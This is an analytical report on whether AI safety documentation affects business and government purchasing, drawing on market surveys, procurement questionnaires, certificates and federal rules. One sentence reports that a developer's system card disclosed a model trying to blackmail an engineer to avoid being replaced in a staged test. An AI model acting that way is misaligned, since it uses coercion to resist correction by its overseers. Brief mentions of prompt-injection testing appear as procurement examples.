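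The most transparent companies fit the theory even less well. IBM scored 95, followed by Writer at 72 and AI21 Labs at 66. According to Tully and colleagues, all developers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for 12% of companies' use of language models through an API (the connection that lets software call the model). IBM's score, twice Anthropic's, has not brought it a visible share of that market. This may be because its models are weaker, and a company might even disclose more because it has less to lose.

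Both indexes measure more than safety documentation. Much of the transparency score covers topics such as training data and labour, so a developer could publish the best system card in the industry and still lose points for not disclosing how much electricity it used. The safety grades depend on what a company does as well as what it publishes.

The trend over time doesn't favour the theory either, since companies came to trust the laboratories more while the industry's average transparency score fell. The score dropped from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed their criteria and added new companies. Wang and colleagues found that the share of large companies comfortable buying directly from the laboratories, rather than through a cloud provider, rose from about 40% in March 2024 to about 80% in the latest survey.

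### Models released without a system card

A better test is what happens when a developer releases a major model without the document, because customers can then compare the same developer before and after. Three developers did this within a four-month period in 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25, 2025, and about three weeks later published a model card that critics said lacked detail. In early July, a survey by Menlo Ventures (2025) found that Google had 20% of enterprise usage, and Menlo described Google's recent growth as strong. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise to governments about safety reporting. By the end of the year, Google had 21% of spending, up from 7% in 2023.

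OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025 without a system card, saying it didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. It sold the model through its API to developers and businesses, who ought to care about safety documentation. OpenAI's enterprise share fell from 50% to 34% in the year to late 2024, when it was publishing system cards for its main models, and then to 25% by July 2025. These figures give no evidence that the missing card sped up the decline.

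xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and its model card on August 20. Before the launch, a16z had noted strong interest and early testing from large companies, so xAI did have prospects to lose. Its share of Ramp's customers was still under 2% the following February. The missing card could have put some companies off. So could the antisemitic messages that Grok had posted on X the day before the launch, which any purchasing manager would have heard about.

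The same data do show buyers responding to poor performance. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, and Tully and colleagues name its stagnation as one reason that open-source models' share of enterprise use fell from 19% to 11% in a year. Buyers could tell that Llama was worse than its rivals by using it.

These cases rule out a large, immediate punishment, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. In a random sample of 150 respondents, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about six points. If Google had lost three points, or about a seventh of its enterprise business, over its model card, the loss would have been within the survey's margin of error. Growth from a better model could also have hidden it.

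Customers who dislike what a developer did may also stay because switching models takes work. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October 2026 VentureBeat survey in which 47% of respondents' companies had replaced the model in a production system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering work, 36% needed more than a month, and 13% found it almost effortless. A company is unlikely to take on that much work because a safety document was published three weeks late. In Menlo's 2025 survey, 66% of respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, six times as many as had switched provider.

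High switching costs can't explain everything, because new customers don't face them. A company choosing its first model in May 2025 could have avoided Google and OpenAI with no more effort than reading a news article. If many had done so, Google's growth should eventually have slowed.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, disclosed that Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced in a staged scenario. Newspapers around the world reported this. The same card covered the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. Menlo Ventures found that within a month 45% of Anthropic's users were on Sonnet 4, and the share using the older Sonnet 3.5 had dropped from 83% to 16%. Customers seem to have been about as indifferent to alarming documentation as to missing documentation. This should partly reassure developers who fear that candour will reduce sales, but it also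 suggests that few customers read the documentation closely.

### Anthropic's growth

People who believe that safety pays usually point to Anthropic. It publishes some of the longest system cards in the industry, and Tully and colleagues estimate that its share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers in April 2026, and The Decoder reports that its share there had quadrupled in a year while OpenAI's had grown by only 0.3%. Ramp's customers are mostly American, and Ramp's index counts how many of them pay a developer, regardless of how much they spend. The spring figures also overlap with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which lost it some customers and won it others.

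Another possible explanation for Anthropic's rise is that Claude is good at writing code. Menlo Ventures, despite its stake in Anthropic, attributes the rise to coding and hardly mentions safety. It says the rise began with the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. By late 2025 Anthropic had 54% of the coding market, compared with 21% for OpenAI.

The timing supports this account. Anthropic adopted its safety framework in September 2023, and Menlo put Anthropic's share that year at 12% and OpenAI's at 50%. Anthropic's share rose sharply only after it had a model that programmers preferred. A long-standing practice of publishing safety documentation can't by itself explain a sudden rise, although it could have helped once the model was good enough.

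Menlo's figures also allow a rough estimate of how Anthropic does outside coding. Suppose that coding makes up a fraction c of what companies spend on language models, and that the coding shares apply to that part. The remaining shares are then:

Anthropic outside coding = (40 − 54c) / (1 − c)

OpenAI outside coding = (27 − 21c) / (1 − c)

If coding is a quarter of spending, Anthropic has about 35% of non-coding spending and OpenAI 29%. If coding is half, Anthropic has 26% and OpenAI 33%. Their shares are equal when coding is about 39% of spending.

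The true fraction is probably higher. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) attributes 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify to engineering teams. Ramp's data are a year newer than Menlo's and cover all AI products, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that OpenAI was ahead outside coding in 2025. In the a16z survey, OpenAI also led in chatbots, customer support and searching a company's own documents, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. Wang and colleagues say that executives consistently said they chose Anthropic for those two uses because its capabilities were improving quickly.

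The pattern across industries is a little more favourable to the trust argument. In an earlier analysis, *What drives AI adoption?*, Kharazian found Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in three sectors: information (63% to 54%), finance (52% to 46%) and professional services (47% to 44%). Banks have strict rules about suppliers and staff who review supplier documents, so the lead in finance is what we would expect if the trust argument were right. However, the lead was larger in information, which includes software companies. OpenAI was ahead in every other sector, presumably including health care, where hospitals have at least as much reason as banks to want a careful supplier. Kharazian's explanation is that businesses adopted AI earliest in the three sectors where Anthropic led, and that early adopters were choosing Anthropic.

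Buyers also pay more for Anthropic's models, which could be a premium for trust. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note by an analyst at the data company PitchBook, offers a simpler reason. A model that fails has to try again, and someone has to deal with the failure. If an attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, and each failure costs $17 of a worker's time, then

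cost per completed task = (a + 17 × (1 − p)) / p

An attempt with Claude Opus 4.8 costs $0.60. If it succeeds 90% of the time, each finished task costs (0.60 + 1.70) / 0.9, or $2.56. An attempt with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 costs about $0.13. If it succeeds 75% of the time, each finished task costs $5.83, more than twice as much, because people spend more time dealing with its mistakes.

Rolfes assumed these success rates rather than measuring them, and small changes in them could change the result. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro comes out at $2.62 with a success rate of 88%, so a slightly more reliable Gemini would beat Opus. The formula still explains why a company would pay a premium without reading anything about safety. Customers can measure reliability on their own work in an afternoon, so they don't need the developer to document it.

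Safety documentation may still matter to some customers. A coding agent can change or delete a company's software, so a cautious firm might refuse to use one from a developer it knew little about. Anthropic's system card would then get it considered, and coding performance would decide the sale. Large customers are the most likely to choose this way because they have security teams, and they matter most to revenue. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI and Google also publish safety documentation, so they would usually be considered too, and Anthropic's extra detail would give it no advantage.

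Many purchases never go through such a review. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual users who adopt a tool before their company signs a contract, compared with 7% for ordinary software. Including employees who pay with their own credit cards may bring the AI figure close to 40%. A programmer who tries Claude Code at home, for example, is testing whether it fixes bugs.

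Customer loyalty would be the clearest sign that trust matters, but there is some reason to doubt that customers are loyal. When Anthropic took the lead in April 2026, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* warned that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, did the same tasks more cheaply and that switching was easy. This is compatible with Marshall's finding that switching models can take weeks of work, because a programmer can change assistants far more easily than a company can rebuild an application around a new model. If programmers stayed with Anthropic while a cheaper tool matched its performance, trust would be a plausible explanation. Documentation would be only one possible source of that trust, along with the company's reputation and people's habits.

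### Consumers and safety labels

Consumers are less likely than companies to read a system card, so researchers have tested putting a short label or seal on the product instead. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. Labels increased people's trust in AI systems and their stated willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased people's worries about privacy more than their doubts about how well the system worked.

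*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found a weaker effect. Seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in an AI system, raising it only among people who already trusted the institution that issued the seal. A developer that awarded itself a badge would therefore probably gain little. Participants most wanted seals for independent verification of the system, although they understood these least.

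Both experiments measured trust, and people can trust a product more without paying more for it. König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) tested willingness to pay in *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*. More than 1,000 people in Germany chose between imaginary AI assistants that differed in price and other features, and the researchers used the choices to work out what each feature was worth to them. People would pay extra for an assistant that could explain itself, but not for one that used less energy. An explanation helps the buyer, while lower energy use and protection against catastrophic misuse mostly help everyone else.

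Developers can learn little about system cards from these experiments, which tested certification seals and explanations built into products. None of the participants had a developer's safety report to read or spent their own money on a real AI service. The Los Angeles diners did spend their own money, but they rewarded an inspector's grade that they could read from the pavement. No AI developer's documentation gives consumers anything comparable.

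## What do corporate security and procurement reviews ask for?

At a large company, staff who want to use an AI model usually need approval from security, legal and purchasing. These reviewers mostly want to know what the supplier will do with the company's data, and they use standard documents to find out. A system card is seldom one of them, although it could be useful at several points in the process.

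### One purchase, from request to contract

If a furniture retailer's customer service department wanted an AI model to draft replies to complaints, the purchase would typically go through a business request, a security questionnaire, a legal and privacy review, a pilot and a contract, though companies arrange their reviews differently.

**Business request.** The department's manager explains what the tool is for and which suppliers might provide it. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, advises companies to check how transparent suppliers are before inviting bids. It suggests asking for a "transparency pack" of documentation, training data sources, benchmarks and notes on how the model reaches its outputs. A system card would supply a good part of that pack, so a detailed one could most easily help a developer get shortlisted at this stage. But ISACA offers no figures on how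 many companies follow its advice.

UMass' *Total Contract Manager Risk Questionnaire* (2026) requires University of Massachusetts staff who request a product with AI features to upload a completed HECVAT, a security questionnaire that American universities share. They must also state who will use the tool, what for, and whether the university's data will go into the model. If the supplier will handle sensitive data, the form lists ten documents to upload where available. The list includes a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 report, the supplier's cyber insurance policy and even its organisation chart, but not a system card.

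The retailer's security team sends the supplier a security questionnaire and asks for evidence. The system card's results on prompt injection would be useful here, because a customer could hide instructions to the model in a complaint. Most of the other questions are about the supplier's own systems, such as who can log in and how it encrypts data.

**Legal and privacy review.** Lawyers then look at how long the supplier keeps prompts, whether it trains models on them, and who is liable if something goes wrong. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) recommends that buyers check areas including the supplier's finances, the origin of its training data, data retention, incident reporting and AI insurance. A system card usually has some information on training data and little on the rest. According to the Association of Corporate Counsel's template *Vendor Due Diligence Questionnaire* (2024), the customer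 uses the supplier's answers to decide which terms the contract needs. A frank answer could therefore lead to stricter terms, or to fewer terms if it resolves a concern.

In the pilot, the department tries the model on real complaints. ISACA advises buyers to use their own examples and try to make the system fail. A good system card could suggest what to try, but the retailer would trust results from its own complaints over the developer's.

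The retailer has to put any term it wants to enforce into the contract. These might include a ban on training with its data, a deadline for reporting incidents, and an indemnity against copyright claims. A system card can't replace these terms because it describes a model and contains no commitments. A large customer might hope to bargain for them, but Lewis Silkin warns that the large providers of language models rarely negotiate.

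Many companies get a model inside software they buy from a separate vendor, so they never deal with the model's developer. The vendor answers the questionnaire, and the developer's system card helps only if the vendor cites it.

### SOC 2 and the ISO certificates

Reviewers usually get their evidence from outside auditors. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls over its customers' data. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. To certify a company to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, an auditor confirms that the company has a working system for finding and treating risks to its information. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. It requires companies, for example, to assess a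 system's effects on people and assign responsibility for it.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the other two apply to the organisation and not to any particular model. HITRUST, which certifies the security of AI systems, says that certified organisations still have to deal separately with AI privacy, ethics and transparency.

Reviewers still have good reasons to prefer a certificate to a 200-page system card written by the seller. They can check a certificate in a few minutes and compare suppliers that hold the same one, and someone other than the supplier did the assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advise customers to obtain the provider's audit report or certification, look for gaps that matter to their own use, and raise any concerns.

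A few organisations treat model cards and certificates as alternatives. GovRAMP, which works on cloud security for American state and local governments, suggests that buyers request a published model card or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of making suppliers fill in another form.

### How many questions could a system card answer?

The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, publishes the questions it puts to suppliers of generative AI. Its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) has 53 questions, in addition to its ordinary security and privacy reviews. The third asks whether there is "a model card, datasheet, data statement, system card" or similar documentation and requests copies, and the fourth asks whether the public can see it. Later questions cover subjects that no system card does, such as whether the supplier will give "contractual guarantees that our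 data won't be used to train the system(s)".

The table gives a rough count of the questions that a frontier developer could answer from its system card. The count assumes that the developer sells directly to the ACLU and that its card resembles Anthropic's cards, which have usually included bias tests and a short description of the training data. Another reader might classify a few questions differently.

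| Part of the ACLU questionnaire | Questions | Card answers | Card answers in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| General transparency | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Training data | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Privacy and copyright | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Bias and fairness | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Environmental impacts | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Other deployment details | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 53 | 13 | 7 |

The card answers about a quarter of the questions from the ACLU, which cares more about documentation than most buyers do. Three of the 13 require only that a card exists. The other ten require some results on accuracy, hallucinations, adversarial testing, bias and filters, which a developer could fit into 40 pages. Anthropic's 50 pages on alignment would add little. The ACLU might still prefer the longer card, since a person reads the answers and can form an opinion, but its form has no points for length or candour.

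Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) puts more weight on detail, and gives an example of a weak answer and a strong one for each of its 18 questions. On safety, the weak answer begins "We rely on the underlying model's built-in safety features". The strong answer describes how staff tried to trick a chatbot into revealing confidential salary data, succeeded twice in ten attempts, and changed the chatbot's instructions before release. On performance, the strong answer describes a pilot in which the AI summarised 50 past meetings and staff rated its accuracy at 4.5 out of 5.

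Purdue accepts model cards as evidence if the supplier points to the relevant page or section. A system card would supply material for about eight of the 18 answers, but it wouldn't complete any of them, because Purdue is reviewing a particular use of the model. Whoever builds the chatbot has to supply the detail that Purdue rewards. The model's developer could help by publishing test methods that its customers can repeat.

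The HECVAT questionnaire has 321 questions, 32 of them about AI, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide from a company that sells software for handling such questionnaires. The AI questions apply only if the supplier uses AI or plans to within 12 months. LiquidFiles' *HECVAT* response, for example, describes a supplier with no AI features and marks the whole AI tab "Not Applicable".

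SaltyCloud's summary has 16 topics that apply to a supplier of language models. A developer could use its system card to address about three of them: its framework for managing AI risk, how it measures those risks, and how it detects harmful inputs. It could partly cover another three, including the training data. The other ten concern matters such as whether a university can switch off the AI features, whether the supplier can remove sensitive data from the system, and whether it logs what the AI does. According to HECVAT Pro's *User Data Training & Model Influence*, one of the 32 questions is whether the information customers enter influences the model.

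The HECVAT workbook turns a supplier's answers into a score. Craciun's *Vendor Assessment (HECVAT)* reports that the classroom software Socrative got 89% overall and 83% in the privacy evaluation. HECVAT is therefore a scored criterion, at least on paper, and a better answer could improve a supplier's position. If all 321 questions applied and counted equally, three better answers would raise the score by less than one percentage point. But universities can adjust the weights. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025), an announcement from the association of university IT professionals that maintains the toolkit, explains that universities can choose which categories count and mark some items as non-negotiable. A university that cared about AI risk could give it far more weight.

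EDUCAUSE also tells suppliers they need to complete HECVAT only once a year. System cards come out with each new model, so a developer that releases several models a year would send universities the same answers for all of them, and the review might never include the new cards.

Most questions in other standard questionnaires are about procedures. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as a sample question. A supplier can say yes and attach the policy, but no system card would contain the answer. The questions follow the Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix*, which has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and maps them to ISO/IEC 42001 and 27001. A supplier that holds those certificates will therefore already have much of the evidence.

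Risk Ledger, a company that runs security checks on suppliers, asks them *Is client data and information (e.g. prompts) used to train AI models*. It also asks, in *Does your organisation have processes in place to identify, triage and remediate*, how they deal with the effects of model updates, even when the model comes from another company. A system card could help suppliers manage those updates. A software company that has built on Claude needs to know what will change when Anthropic replaces the model, and the new card gives it a list of behaviours to retest.

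### What slows a purchase down

The best independent data on these reviews come from universities. EDUCAUSE (2025) polled its members over three days in May 2025 and got 270 responses. Of the respondents, 86% said their institutions look at data security when they review AI products. The same share named compliance with data laws, and 77% named the use of institutional data to train models. Algorithmic bias came last on the list, at 30%, and is the only one of these four factors that system cards commonly cover.

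This may be because of who does the reviewing. Technology staff take part at 94% of respondents' institutions and cybersecurity or privacy staff at 85%, but teaching staff at only 58%.

Respondents could choose up to three challenges. The most common was the speed at which AI products change (45%), followed by weak AI governance at their own institution (40%), cost (32%) and opaque contract terms (21%). When EDUCAUSE asked what helped most, general procurement processes came first (33%) and clear contract terms second (24%). A shorter contract would apparently speed up sales to universities more than a longer system card would. Documentation might help with the speed of change, but only if institutions review products again after buying them, as 36% of those with a process for buying AI do.

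EDUCAUSE calls these polls less formal than its survey research, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. It reports that 63% of respondents' procurement processes account for AI or soon will, but the figures for the two groups, 49% and 10%, add up to 59%. It also reports that 44% of larger institutions and 27% of smaller ones already account for AI, both below the overall 49%. The rankings are probably more reliable than the exact percentages. Universities also differ from businesses, and the poll recorded opinions about obstacles and did not measure how many weeks each one added.

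Companies that sell help with these questionnaires make bolder claims. HECVAT Pro's *AI Risk Management Framework* says a documented framework "accelerates security reviews", and HECVAT Pro also promises faster deals and better insurance rates to companies that can show they have measured their AI risks. HECVAT Pro gives no data for these claims, so they are marketing. SaltyCloud's warning that suppliers without AI documentation may face delays or disqualification is more believable, since UMass won't process an AI purchase without a HECVAT. But that penalty is for having no document, so even a thin one would avoid it.

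A developer could test the claim cheaply by sending its system card to all prospective customers, also giving half of them a short guide that matches common security questions to pages of the card, and comparing how many days each group takes to sign. The result would at least show whether making the card's contents easier to find speeds up sales.

### What older certificates did for sales

Certificates have existed long enough for researchers to check whether they pay off financially. The best-known study is of ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards. A certified factory has documented its processes and had an auditor inspect them, but its products may be no better than anyone else's.

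*The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) followed American manufacturing plants over 11 years. Plants grew faster after certification, and operational improvements did not account for the increase. The gain was larger where buyers had more trouble getting information about suppliers. This suggests that buyers used the certificate as a sign of a good supplier.

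Economists call such a sign a signal, and it works only if good suppliers can get it more cheaply than bad ones. If a certificate brings in $100,000 of extra profit, a well-run plant might spend $50,000 preparing for the audit, while a chaotic one would first have to spend $200,000 reorganising itself. Only the well-run plant would seek the certificate, so buyers can reasonably prefer certified plants without knowing anything else about them.

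The evidence on ISO 27001 is less encouraging. Hsu, Wang and Lu (2016), in *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance*, found no significant improvement in the performance of certified firms. Deane and colleagues (2019) found that share prices rose when firms announced security certifications. Investors therefore expected a benefit, but the price rise doesn't show that customers provided one. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because firms often seek a certificate when a large customer demands it. Their sales might then rise because of that customer, whose deal required the certificate.

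Some of this may carry over to AI. Buyers can judge a model's writing or coding for themselves but struggle to judge its safety, and Terlaak and King found the largest gains where buyers had this kind of difficulty. An audited safety report might therefore help a developer sell, especially one that buyers don't know. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain less, since most corporate buyers already know them.

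An unaudited system card is a much weaker signal, because a careless developer could run a few easy tests and describe them at length. The studies also compared firms with a certificate to firms without one, so they offer no evidence that a more detailed document earns more than a basic one.

The findings of outside testers are the part of a system card closest to a certificate. Security reviewers would give these findings more weight if they knew the testers, but few purchasing departments are likely to have heard of testers such as METR.

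## Do governments favour better-documented AI when they buy?

Many public agencies choose suppliers on published criteria, so they could give points for detailed documentation. Since December 2025, US federal agencies have had to request documentation for every model they buy. Developers therefore need the documents to sell to these agencies, but the agencies have little reason to prefer a detailed set to a thin one.

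### What federal agencies must request

The requirement comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from vendors when they invite offers for a large language model:

- an acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the model
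- a model, system or data card
- resources that help people use the model, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a channel for user feedback, for which a general inbox is enough

The big laboratories already have all four. Vought describes what a card often contains (a summary of the training process, the risks and safeguards, and benchmark scores) but doesn't specify a length or level of detail. He also notes that vendors rarely produce all three types of card. A ten-page model card therefore seems to meet the request as well as a 200-page system card.

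The memorandum, M-26-04, carries out a July 2025 executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that the developer has not deliberately built partisan judgements into the model's answers. Agencies must get enough information to decide whether a model complies with both principles, neither of which covers catastrophic risk.

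Documents can't fully settle whether a model is politically neutral either. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) cites a paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which concluded that true political neutrality in AI is impossible in theory and in practice. A developer can publish its model's answers to a set of political questions, but a buyer checking for neutrality would want stronger evidence.

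An agency may also ask for more, for instance because members of the public will use the model. The optional items include:

- how training affected the accuracy of the model's answers, and whether any of it took place outside the United States
- the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the kinds of output that filters block
- the methods and results of tests for bias, and benchmark scores for honesty and accuracy
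- changes made to comply with the rules of any other government
- changes made by a reseller

A detailed system card is most useful here, because a developer that already publishes its bias tests and methods can answer questions quickly. But openness might also hurt the developer, since an official checking for truth-seeking could count Anthropic's finding about Claude Fable 5.1's honesty under pressure against the model.

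Vought said agencies should, where practicable, avoid making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. He also recognised that agencies often buy through resellers, who can pass on only what the developer is willing to share. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, to models under free open-source licences or to AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. It lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

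Vendors can lose contracts over missing documents. Vought told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a vendor also risks protests from losing bidders, liability for false claims and a ban from federal contracting. The law firm adds that the memorandum does not rule out any particular model, and that many developers already publish at least some of the information.

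### How the Energy Department applied it

Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, takes its title from the memorandum but goes further.

Before inviting offers for an AI system, the department's staff must assess its likely impact, including its effects on privacy and civil rights and the bias testing it will need. If they rate the impact as high, they need written agreement from the chief AI officer, a legal review and approval from the cybersecurity office. The invitation to vendors should then set minimum accuracy levels and ask for a bias testing plan, an account of where the data came from, security certifications and "model documentation and transparency disclosures".

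The letter comes with a standard clause for contracts. Under it, a contractor must supply:

- an acceptable use policy
- a description of the system's capabilities, intended uses, limitations and known risks
- a data card or something equivalent
- guidance for users

The contractor also has to document failure modes, including subjects on which the system is less reliable, and give written notice before material changes to the model or its safety policies. If the department asks, the contractor must provide further information, such as the results of adversarial testing done before launch.

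These duties match the contents of a good system card more closely than OMB's minimum does. A developer that has already documented its system's limitations carefully would find them easy to meet, while one that has published only benchmark scores would have to write something new. However, the contractor must provide the documentation "at no additional cost" to the department. If the contractor falls short and doesn't fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system and record the failure in its evaluation of the contractor's past performance.

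Federal agencies commonly consider a bidder's past-performance record when they compare offers, so a developer that fails to deliver its documents could lose a later contract. The clause has no bonus for a contractor that delivers more than it promised.

For now, the letter excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run the national laboratories. The department says it first needs to work out how the policy should apply to research. The exclusion covers laboratories that employ many of the scientists best able to understand a system card's results on hazardous biology or cyberattacks.

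### Pass-or-fail requirement or scored criterion?

Under M-26-04 a card is a pass-or-fail requirement unless an agency decides otherwise. The memorandum's twelfth footnote also lets agencies reward better documentation by using the disclosures to evaluate offers, but only if they put relevant evaluation factors in the solicitation, the document that invites vendors to bid.

The Energy Department came close to favouring better-documented AI when it told contracting officers in a letter that solicitations should include "evaluation criteria addressing responsible AI and risk mitigation capability". A bidder could score well on such criteria by submitting a detailed system card, but also by describing its staff, monitoring or plan for human review. The letter sets no weight for the criteria, so one officer might give them 20 points out of 100 and another might use them only to break ties.

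Jose Arrieta, a former federal procurement executive who now runs a technology company, is more optimistic. He said in a Federal News Network article that M-26-04 "creates a structure that rewards disciplined AI platforms". This is somewhat convincing if he means that careless vendors will fail to meet the minimum requirements. But those requirements are very easy to meet, and Arrieta also said that agencies would need new templates and a guide to vetting vendors before they could apply the memorandum well.

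Neither OMB nor the Energy Department cites a solicitation that has awarded points for documentation. Since agencies publish most large solicitations, a researcher could count how many list documentation as an evaluation factor, then check whether the bidders with better documents won. Agencies may not know this themselves. In *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, TAIRC describes an April 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review covered 13 AI purchases by four agencies and found that none of the agencies was systematically collecting lessons from them. If an official found that scoring documents led to better choices, colleagues elsewhere might never hear about it.

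TAIRC, a research programme on AI evaluation, also offers a reason why agencies might be right not to give cards much weight in scoring. A card describes a model in general, but an agency uses the model with its own documents, instructions and filters, and perhaps with a reseller's changes, any of which can alter the results. OMB's earlier guidance on buying AI tells agencies to test products themselves where they can, preferably with data the vendor hasn't seen.

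### Six months of changes to one contract clause

Government purchasing rules have also become less demanding about documentation, partly because vendors objected. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, proposed terms for AI purchases. According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026), the terms would have required vendors to disclose how they trained their models, their systems' limitations and whether they had changed a model to comply with foreign rules.

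The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association of government suppliers, objected in its *FINAL Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), warning that unnecessarily burdensome terms could drive companies out of the government market. It listed disclosures and documentation among the subjects of its members' feedback. If most members had expected documentation to win them contracts, they would presumably have been keener on it. A minority with excellent documents might still have gained, since stricter terms would have kept out some of their rivals.

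GSA's second draft of the clause, published in June, exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final clause on September 28, effective October 19. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that it replaced the detailed duties on neutrality with a single promise to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. Vendors must still hand over documentation and testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles if the government asks, according to FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'*.

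FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the government may run automated assessments of a model's bias, truthfulness and safety, and may stop using the model at any time. The contractor must also tell the government within seven days about a change that significantly weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. A reseller therefore has a reason to prefer a developer that reports such changes promptly, because the reseller answers to the government for a model it doesn't control.

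Certificates still have an advantage over system cards here. According to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors who have to show that their subcontractors can be trusted with government data can use existing audits, certificates or an authorisation from FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services.

### The European Union's version

European public buyers can also reward documentation. The EU's main procurement directive, from 2014, lets them judge offers on quality as well as price, as long as the criteria relate to what they are buying and they publish the weights in advance. A city could therefore give ten points for evidence of how a benefits chatbot was tested. The directive leaves that choice to the city, much as Vought's footnote leaves it to an American agency.

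In 2025 the EU's community of public buyers updated its model contract clauses for AI, which are voluntary and treat documentation mainly as a deliverable. The supplier of a high-risk system hands over technical documentation and instructions for use with the product. The clauses differ in purpose from the American memorandum because they follow the EU's AI Act, which aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A developer's safety work is more relevant to those aims than to political neutrality, but an adequate document is enough to satisfy the clause.

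### What vendors write when governments ask

The best evidence on how vendors respond to public buyers comes from American cities, counties and states. In 2023, local and state governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which wrote a standard form called the AI FactSheet. Vendors use it to answer 23 open-ended questions about their system, including its training data, its performance and how they manage its risks. The coalition now has more than 600 public-sector members and publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry. Vendors generally have to complete a FactSheet before they can join the coalition or sell to its members.

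In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and the consultancy TechBetter examined how well the form works. They analysed 39 sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored each sheet from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation. They settled disagreements by discussion.

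Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. They disclosed much less about training data and performance. The table gives the number of sheets at each score, with an example. The counts for a 3 on training data and a 2 on performance were calculated by subtracting the other counts from the total.

| Score | Training data | Performance |
|---|---|---|
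| 1 | 22 sheets. A vendor of object-detection software said that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods" | 21 sheets. A chatbot vendor claimed "high accuracy" in its own tests |
| 2 | 10 sheets. A chatbot vendor had trained on web pages that its government customers had published | 18 sheets. A chatbot vendor reported precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, but not how it had measured it |
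| 3 | 7 sheets. A writing tool used anonymised samples of text from people with free accounts | None |

The 21 sheets with the lowest score on performance contained no results, even though the form calls for them. Eighteen of them mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no number. None of the vendors that did report results used a public dataset, so an agency couldn't compare two products or check a claim for itself.

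So many gaps suggest that vendors didn't expect agencies to treat missing answers as a bad sign. They had some reason to think this. The coalition's own review mainly checks whether a sheet is complete, and leaves each government to judge the quality of the answers. An official from one city told the researchers, "We don't want to get technical about how [the AI] works", and wanted to know how the product would solve the city's problem.

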